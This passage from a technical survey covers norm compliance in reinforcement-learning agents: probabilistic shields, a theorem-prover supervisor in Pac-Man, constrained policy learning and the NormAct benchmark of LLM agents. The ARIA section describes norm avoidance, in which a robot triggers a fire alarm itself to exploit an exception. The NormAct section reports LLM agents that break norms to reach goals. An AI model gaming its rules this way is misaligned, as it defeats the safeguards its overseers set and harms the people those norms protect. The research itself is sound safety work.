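With more states, the exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store. The shield instead keeps an upper and a lower bound on the probability of each state, and updates these bounds with linear programs. The bounds may include beliefs that could not arise, so the shield can block an action unnecessarily, but it never allows one that it should have blocked.

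### Limits per step and limits per run

The threshold applies to one action at a time. Suppose that each step of a run has a violation probability of 0.05, and that the steps are independent. Over twenty steps, the probability of at least one violation is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

A shield with a limit of 0.05 per step can therefore allow a policy that violates a norm in nearly two runs out of three. If the same hidden fact determines whether every step is a violation, the probability of a violation during the run can stay as low as 0.05, but a designer cannot usually count on this. To keep that probability below 0.05 without assuming anything about how the steps are related, the designer could limit each of the twenty steps to 0.0025, but the shield would then block many more actions. The shield could also keep a risk budget for the run and subtract each action's risk from it, much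 as Ho and colleagues' planner does with expected costs.

The guarantee that Scarbro and Mangal prove shows the same effect. Suppose that an action from the ordinary shield's list keeps the system safe for one more step with probability at least $\gamma$. Over $H$ steps, the guarantee is then

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr(\text{no violation in } H \text{ steps})\ \ge\ (\beta\gamma)^H\Big]\ \ge\ \lambda.$$

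The outer probability covers the chance that the examples were misleading, and the inner one covers what happens during the run. With $\beta=0.95$, $\gamma=1$ and twenty steps, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is only 0.358. The guarantee also assumes the network's error rates have not changed since the examples were collected, so it does not hold if the camera lens later fogs up.

### Failing or getting stuck

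Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields with the same trained agents. In TaxiNet, an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway for 20 steps, and the error rates come from a real neural network. In Obstacle, an agent crosses a grid for 25 steps and has only three possible observations for 50 states. A run fails if the agent reaches an unsafe state, and gets stuck if the shield blocks every action. The table shows the percentage of 200 runs that ended each way, with each shield at the threshold that gave the fewest failures:

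| What the shield tracks | TaxiNet, failed | TaxiNet, stuck | Obstacle, failed | Obstacle, stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5 | 91.5 | 1–2 | 98–99 |
| One belief, from the estimated rates | 35.5 | 15.5 | 16 | 52 |
| A sample of possible beliefs | 26.5 | 26.5 | 8 | 86 |
| Bounds on all possible beliefs | 25.5 | 21.5 | 6 | 80 |
| Belief support | – | Almost all | 1–2 | 98–99 |

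On TaxiNet, the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues had no winning supports, so it blocked the aircraft almost from the start. The delivery robot has the same problem, but TaxiNet uses real perception data. The network confuses so many positions that no action is safe in all the positions the aircraft might be in. A support includes every possible state regardless of its probability, so a state with probability 0.0001 counts as much as one with probability 0.49.

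Tracking bounds reduced failures compared with tracking a single belief, but a quarter of the TaxiNet runs still failed. On Obstacle, it cut the share of runs that finished safely from 32% to 14%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to an agent that gets stuck, since an aircraft that stops on a runway is not safe either. The lowest failure rates may be partly luck, because the researchers picked the best of nine thresholds for most of the shields. In the TaxiNet test of the bounds, the failure rate was higher at a threshold of 0.95 (34%) than at 0.90 (25.5%).

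In the other two tasks, the extra computation was unnecessary or impossible. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and each observation almost identifies the state, 97% to 99% of runs finished safely with each shield at its best threshold. Refuel, with 344 states, was too large for the method that tracks bounds. The sampling method could handle it, but every run got stuck at the safest threshold.

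### The normative supervisor

These shields work with lists of states to avoid or reach. Norms often come with exceptions, definitions and duties that apply after a violation, which are awkward to put in that form. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes a normative supervisor that checks actions against written rules. At each step it does the following:

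1. It translates what the agent observes into facts, such as the positions of nearby objects.
2. It translates the norms into rules of a defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule for an obligation can give way to an exception or to a rule with higher priority.
3. It runs a theorem prover called SPINdle to find out which obligations follow from the facts and rules.
4. It removes the actions that would violate an obligation, and the agent takes whichever remaining action its learned policy values most.
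5. If no action complies, it offers the agent the actions that violate the fewest norms.

The rules include definitions of the form "X counts as Y", as well as obligations and permissions. In one test, a travelling merchant must be environmentally friendly. Cutting down a tree counts as deforestation, which counts as not being environmentally friendly, but the merchant may take wood if it has none. The trained merchant collected one piece of wood and left the other trees alone.

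A second merchant has a contrary-to-duty obligation. It must stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it there, it must give up its goods. The only way out of its home region leads through danger. Neufeld first translated these norms into linear temporal logic. When the formula included both norms, the merchant could never leave home. Dropping the prohibition left it with no reason to avoid a second dangerous area. With the supervisor, the merchant crossed the first area, gave up its goods when attacked, and took a safe route around the second.

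Neufeld built two versions of the supervisor. The faster one usually runs the prover once per step and removes an action only if the prover derives a prohibition of that action. If two actions would each fulfil the same obligation, a rule that passes the obligation down to the actions makes both obligatory. Since the agent can take only one, each also becomes forbidden. The slower version avoids this conflict by testing each action in turn. It assumes that the agent has taken the action, runs the prover, and counts the unfulfilled obligations. Neufeld proves that, when no action complies, this version picks the actions with the fewest violations.

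### Pac-Man with norms

The larger tests used Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects food in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a power pellet, the player can eat the ghosts for extra points, but the norm was not to eat them. The ghosts move unpredictably, so under the rules a move counts as eating a ghost if it could plausibly lead to that.

With the supervisor, an agent that had learned to eat ghosts won 90.7% of 1,000 games and ate 0.043 ghosts per game. It ate ghosts only when it had no compliant move, usually because it was in a corridor between two ghosts. The prover took about a millisecond per step on average. In a much smaller maze, the agent ate no ghosts, but its win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6%.

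The supervisor can disrupt a policy that the agent learned without it. When Neufeld also banned the squares with power pellets, the agent won only 13.9% of its games, although it could in principle have won them all. Its policy kept selecting moves that the supervisor blocked, and the next best choice was sometimes to stand still. Agents that learn with a shield in place can adapt to it, and Neufeld also uses the supervisor's judgements to train agents.

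Counting violations also brings back the additive fallacy, since two minor violations count as worse than one serious one. To make eating the blue ghost worse than eating the orange one, Neufeld added a second prohibition that covered only the blue ghost. The agent then ate 0.002 blue ghosts and 0.034 orange ones per game. This works for two levels of severity, but with many levels, a designer would need more and more copies of the more serious rules.

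### Choosing between a shield and a supervisor

A shield looks ahead, so it would have kept Pac-Man away from the power pellets unless some policy was sure to avoid the ghosts afterwards. Unlike a shield, the supervisor needs no model of how the game works, but it stops only immediate violations, so it lets the agent walk into a corridor where every later move is forbidden. In an early test, the agent also ate a ghost after a move that broke none of the rules, because they reached a power pellet at the same moment.

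The supervisor is more useful than a shield once something has gone wrong. If the current support is not winning, a shield gives the agent no guidance, whereas the supervisor can still pick the least bad action and apply any repair duty. The supervisor can also apply a new norm at the next step, while a shield may take minutes or hours to recompute. However, the supervisor's guarantee is weaker, because it covers only the choice at each step, as judged by the rules, and does not limit the number of violations over a run.

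The supervisor also treats its facts as certain. If it translated a single "empty" reading into the fact that nobody is asleep, it would let the delivery robot in. The designer could instead have the robot compute the probability that someone is asleep and send the supervisor whether it is above or below 0.05. A rule could then forbid entry above that limit, except during a fire alarm, and require the robot to report every entry.

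## Learning to follow norms without a given model

Neufeld's normative supervisor can filter Pac-Man's moves without a model of the game because it checks only the next move. To avoid violating a norm several steps later, an agent needs to know how likely each outcome of its actions is. Most of the planners described so far received these probabilities from a designer. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to learn them, usually through reinforcement learning.

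An agent may violate norms while it is still learning. For example, a delivery robot that doesn't know how often its sensor misses a sleeper can find out by entering rooms after "empty" readings, but it will wake people. A shield would prevent this, but it needs a list of the possible transitions. Training in a simulator harms nobody, but the robot then learns the simulator's probabilities, which may differ from those in the building.

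The agent's guarantees also become statistical, like those of Scarbro and Mangal's shield, because the data may be misleading. If nobody happens to be asleep during the robot's first fifty visits, a dangerous policy will look safe.

### Learning from violation signals

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses the supervisor as a teacher. Designers usually train agents to obey norms by choosing which actions to penalize in which states. This is difficult when the norms include definitions and exceptions, so Neufeld leaves it to the theorem prover. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives the signal

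$$R_N(s,a)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the prover derives that } a \text{ is forbidden in } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent learns through Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows each action. After the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$, the standard update is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big],$$

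where the learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far one experience changes the estimate. The update contains no transition probabilities. Likely outcomes simply occur more often and so affect the estimate more.

Neufeld's agents keep one set of estimates for the task and another for violations. They combine the two either by adding them, with a weight $w$ on violations, or by ranking actions by violations first and using the task estimates to break ties.

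Neufeld calls a policy ethical if no other policy has a better expected total of violation signals from any state. An ethical-optimal policy earns the most task reward among the ethical ones. If an ethical policy exists and the estimates are correct, both ranking violations first and adding the estimates with a suitable $w$ produce an ethical-optimal policy. An ethical policy may still violate norms if the agent cannot avoid it.

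The size of the penalty does not affect which policies are ethical, since changing it from −1 to −2 doubles every policy's total penalty and leaves their order unchanged. Neufeld presents this as a solution to the problem of choosing penalties, and it is one for the ranked method. In the weighted method, however, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling $w$, so the designer still has to find a large enough number.

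Neufeld tested the method in a small Pac-Man game with one randomly moving ghost. The rules required Pac-Man to be benevolent, and eating the ghost counted as not being benevolent, although it earned 200 points. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000:

| Training | Supervisor filters moves | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
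| Task reward and violation signal | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Task reward and violation signal | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The weighted and ranked methods gave identical results. Without the filter, agents trained on the signal still ate a ghost about once every seven games. The same agents almost never ate a ghost with the filter on, so most of these violations were avoidable. The agents had not learned an ethical policy in Neufeld's sense, and the theorem does not establish how many games that would take. Combining training with the filter gave the best results. Agents learned in training to avoid situations where the filter would have to intervene, and the filter stopped most of the remaining violations.

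A larger maze has too many states for a table of estimates, so Neufeld calculated the estimates from a few features of each state, such as the number of ghosts nearby. After 300 training games, the weighted agent ate 0.034 ghosts per game without a filter. An agent trained only on the task ate slightly more with the filter and 1.669 per game without it. The ranked agent never left its starting position, where it could not violate any norm.

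Neufeld then added a permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The weighted agent kept avoiding both, because its features did not include colour. When Neufeld gave it a separate feature for each ghost, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

The signal cannot represent contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose the delivery robot ought to take the detour but, if it enters the room, ought to enter silently. The robot can take only one action at a time, so the duty to take the detour forbids every other action. Entering silently and entering with the loudspeaker on then receive the same penalty. Neufeld suggests grading the penalties by how much of the rules an action violates, but leaves open whether an agent could learn from them without further help from the supervisor.

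### Improving a policy under a deontic constraint

Neufeld's signal judges single actions. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead constrain the whole policy. They write norms in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which attaches probability limits to temporal formulas. For example,

$$P_{\ge 0.85}(\neg\text{hazard}\;U\;\text{goal})$$

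requires the agent to reach the goal without first entering a hazard, with probability at least 0.85.

The deontic part comes from expected act utilitarianism, a logic of what an agent "sees to". *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) extends it to whole policies. In this version, an agent ought to see to it that a formula holds if the formula holds under every policy that maximises expected utility.

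This definition makes obligations depend on the utility. In one of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's examples, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital, and 30% of its moves go in the wrong direction. It gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 anywhere else, so its best policy is to take the shortest route. The designers also want it to avoid a playground in at least 75% of runs, but the reward doesn't reflect this.

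Makarova and Abbas therefore assume a second, deontic reward, under which the required behaviour would be optimal, but nobody writes this reward down. They acknowledge that deciding which behaviour deserves a high deontic reward would require a logical description of good behaviour, which the reward was supposed to supply. Their algorithm uses only the PCTL formula and the ordinary reward.

For a formula $P_{\ge\lambda}(\Phi\,U\,\Psi)$, the algorithm works as follows:

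1. Find a policy $\pi$ that satisfies the formula.
2. For each state $s$, compute $x(s)$, the probability that a run from $s$ under $\pi$ satisfies $\Phi\,U\,\Psi$. This is model checking, and it requires solving a set of linear equations.
3. Choose a state $s$ and compute, for each action, the probability of success if the agent takes that action once and then follows $\pi$:
$$Y(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,x(s').$$
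4. Keep the actions with $Y(s,a)\ge\lambda$. If success is already impossible from $s$, keep them all.
5. Among these actions, find the one with the highest expected reward, and change $\pi(s)$ to it if this is an improvement.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other states until a full pass changes nothing.

Steps 2 and 3 use the transition function $T$, so the agent needs a model, either from its designer or from earlier learning, even though the paper presents this as reinforcement learning. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in that model. The agent also has to see the full state.

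Makarova and Abbas give a proof that the algorithm stops at a policy that satisfies the formula and cannot be improved by any permitted change in a single state. The part showing that the formula stays satisfied has a gap, because step 4 checks the probability from the state where the action changes, while the norm concerns the probability from the start.

Suppose that $\lambda=0.5$ and that the first move leads to state $s$ half the time and to a dead end otherwise. The current action in $s$ always succeeds, so the policy just meets the limit. Another action earns more but succeeds only half the time. It passes the test in step 4 because $0.5\ge 0.5$, but switching to it lowers the probability of success from the start to 0.25. A designer can avoid this by recomputing the probability from the starting state before accepting each change.

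The tests used two small MDPs. In the first, which has four states, the agent had to reach a certain state with probability at least 0.4. The algorithm changed two actions, which raised the expected reward from 69.98 to 71.05, the best possible value. The second represents a robot on a six-cell grid. With a required probability of 0.3, the algorithm stopped at an expected reward of 26.03, although the best policy that met the requirement earned 78.71. Improving the algorithm's policy would have required changing more than one action at once.

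Makarova and Abbas then let the algorithm sometimes pick a random action from those that passed step 4. On the grid, with the hazard formula above, this found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. They identified the best policies by checking every possible policy, which is feasible only for very small problems.

### Learning under a chance constraint

In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) learn the model from data and account for its errors. Under their chance constraint, the discounted total cost of a run may exceed a budget $d$ with probability at most $\delta$.

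The difficulty is that the learner compares many policies using the same data. Even if each test is usually right, the policy that looks best may owe its result to luck. Lu and Yi avoid this by attaching the uncertainty to the transition probabilities instead of the policies:

1. For each state and action, draw $n$ samples of the next state.
2. Build a set $\mathcal C_{s,a}$ of all the transition probabilities that are reasonably consistent with those samples.
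3. Add the remaining budget $b$ to the state. Round the budget down and every cost up, so that rounding can only overstate the risk.
4. For each policy, calculate the highest probability of overspending that the sets allow. At step $h$, with $a$ as the policy's action and $b'$ as the budget after paying for it, this is
$$\bar q(s,b,h)=\max_{p\in\mathcal C_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bar q(s',b',h+1).$$
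At the last step, $\bar q$ is 1 if the budget is overspent and 0 otherwise.
5. Return the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose worst-case probability is safely below $\delta$. If there is none, return "unresolved".

This is robust planning with uncertainty sets built from data. If every set contains the true probabilities, the limits hold for all policies at once, including whichever one the learner picks.

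With probability at least $1-\zeta$ over the samples, the returned policy satisfies the original constraint. Apart from any error in the optimization itself, its reward is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that meets the rounded constraint with a margin $\rho$ to spare. Let $L=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the average length of a run if discounting represents the chance that the run ends at each step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples this takes is

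$$|S|\,|A|\,\Big(\frac{L^3}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{L}{\rho^2}\Big).$$

The first term comes from estimating rewards and the second from checking safety. Halving the margin quadruples the second term. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do substantially better in general.

The theorem assumes that each action has only a few possible next states and that the learner knows the rewards and costs. It also assumes that a program can find the best certified policy, although Lu and Yi show that finding an optimal deterministic policy under such a constraint is NP-hard even when the model is known. The learner must also be able to sample any action in any state, which usually requires a simulator. The guarantee covers only the returned policy, not what happens during sampling.

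One experiment involved a battery on a simulated power network, with 880 state-action pairs and 145 candidate policies. The probability of too much overloading had to be at most 0.15. Lu and Yi repeated the experiment 60 times at each sample size:

| Samples per pair | Trials that returned a policy | Trials that found the best permitted policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 59 | 0 |
| 3,750 | 60 | 8 |
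| 4,000 | 60 | 52 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 60 |

Even this small problem took 4.4 million samples to solve reliably. A comparison method limited the expected cost, which is a sufficient but stricter condition. It returned nothing with up to 10,000 samples per pair. With a million, its average reward was 4.455, compared with 4.464 for the best permitted policy. The gain in reward was tiny here, but the new method needed far fewer samples. In a second, artificial problem, the rewards differed more (4.400 compared with 3.908).

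Lu and Yi also give a method that improves a randomised policy directly from complete runs, without estimating the model. The method then tests the resulting policy on fresh runs and rejects it if the estimated risk is too high. On the artificial problem, with the violation probability limited to 0.13, training took 168 million runs. The chosen policy violated the constraint with probability 0.126 and passed a test of about 600,000 further runs. The last policy in training had a violation probability of about 0.128. At that rate, 168 million runs would contain over 21 million violations. These are harmless in a simulator, but a robot could not be trained this way among sleeping people.

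### Learning the exceptions

All three methods start from norms that somebody has written down. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz's 2026 doctoral thesis, tries to reduce this work. Its norms come from stakeholders, such as a device's user, its manufacturer and the police, who may disagree about when a norm applies. The designer still supplies the norms, by hand or with an existing program that extracts them from data, but a new algorithm, ARIA, then learns their exceptions from records of behaviour.

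ARIA represents what it learns as a graph of arguments that attack each other. An argument for an exception attacks the norm, and a further argument can attack the exception, restoring the norm. During training, advisers that represent the stakeholders use these graphs to determine which norms apply in the current situation. If the agent has violated one, it receives a signal and learns from it much as Neufeld's agents do. Compliance therefore depends on what the agent has learned, and the thesis leaves formal guarantees to future work.

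Alcaraz tested the parts separately. A simulated taxi learned its job under norms such as bans on speeding and on stopping in the road. He compared ARIA's accuracy with that of a standard classifier on benchmark datasets. The benchmark tests measure how well ARIA predicts labels in a table, not how well it finds the exceptions that people would accept.

The thesis also describes the problem of norm avoidance, in which an agent gets around its norms without breaking them. Suppose the delivery robot is allowed to enter an occupied room only during a fire alarm. Once it has learned this exception, it could set off the alarm itself and then go in. It would receive no violation signal, because the prohibition does not apply once the alarm is ringing.

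A designer cannot penalize every action that triggers an exception, because the robot may have a good reason for triggering one, such as a scheduled test of the alarm. Alcaraz's test MDPs therefore differed in whether the agent or something else triggered the exception, whether a fully compliant route existed, and whether a second goal required the agent to pass through a state that triggered the exception.

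### Norms that nobody mentions

Agents built on large language models have absorbed many norms from their training data, so a designer might hope to leave the norms unstated. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NormAct* with 550 simulated everyday scenes. In each scene, the agent has an ordinary goal, such as crossing a road, that it can reach by either following or violating a norm. The norms concern public rules, etiquette, shared resources, privacy and social relationships.

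The agent receives the goal, a list of available actions, a first-person image and a second image that identifies the objects. It returns a complete sequence of actions. One program checks whether the sequence reaches the goal, and another checks whether it follows the norm at every step.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene, with 1,650 trials for each type of instruction. When the instructions did not mention norms, the agents reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. They therefore reached the goal while violating the norm in at least 42.7% of trials. Compliance improved when the instructions named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and improved further when they stated the specific rule. Newer models have replaced all three, so these percentages may be out of date.

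Each scene has one applicable norm, so the test does not show how agents handle conflicts between norms. MoralityGym, another benchmark from 2026, covers norms ranked by priority.

### Three ways to miss a norm

An agent may cut a queue in one of these scenes because it does not know that people expect it to queue, because it does not perceive that the people in the picture are queuing, or because it knows both and still plans as if the norm did not matter. Each failure needs a different remedy, but a low compliance rate does not show which one occurred.

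Zhao and colleagues' other tests help to separate them. With Gemini 3 Pro, they added one of three kinds of information to the instructions:

- general norms retrieved from a database of 150,000 entries;
- a written description of the relevant objects and people, without the norm;
- a hint from a separate model, NormPredictor, which looked at the scene and suggested a norm.

The retrieved norms helped less than the descriptions or the hints. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is recognising the relevant evidence in a scene, not a lack of general knowledge about norms. Naming only a category improved results, which also suggests that the agents had often already learned the rule.

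This evidence does not fully separate perception from planning. Mentioning a queue in a description informs the agent that the queue is there, but also hints that it matters, so the description might also help an agent that had seen the queue and ignored it. To tell the two apart, a tester could ask the agent to describe the scene and state any norms that apply, then compare its answers with a plan it had made without these questions. When Zhao and colleagues made their instructions more explicit, fewer failures came from overlooking the norm, and more of the remaining failures came from conflicts between the goal and the norm, which are closer to planning failures.

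Neufeld's Pac-Man shows the same distinction in a simpler agent. It avoided the blue ghost despite the new permission because its features did not distinguish the ghosts by colour. The rules were correct, so this was a failure of perception. The ranked agent followed the norm by staying still, but it failed at its task.

These tests involved chance more than hidden states. Neufeld's ghosts move at random, and chance also affects the outcomes in the tests by Makarova and Abbas and by Lu and Yi. Apart from the missing ghost colours, those agents could see everything that mattered. NormAct tests neither chance nor partial observation. Its scenes keep the relevant evidence in view, the agent commits to a fixed plan before it can observe any results, and the score depends on the actions it lists, not on whether they succeed. A test of partial observation for the delivery robot would have to hide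 the sleeper behind a door and check whether the robot takes a reading before it enters.
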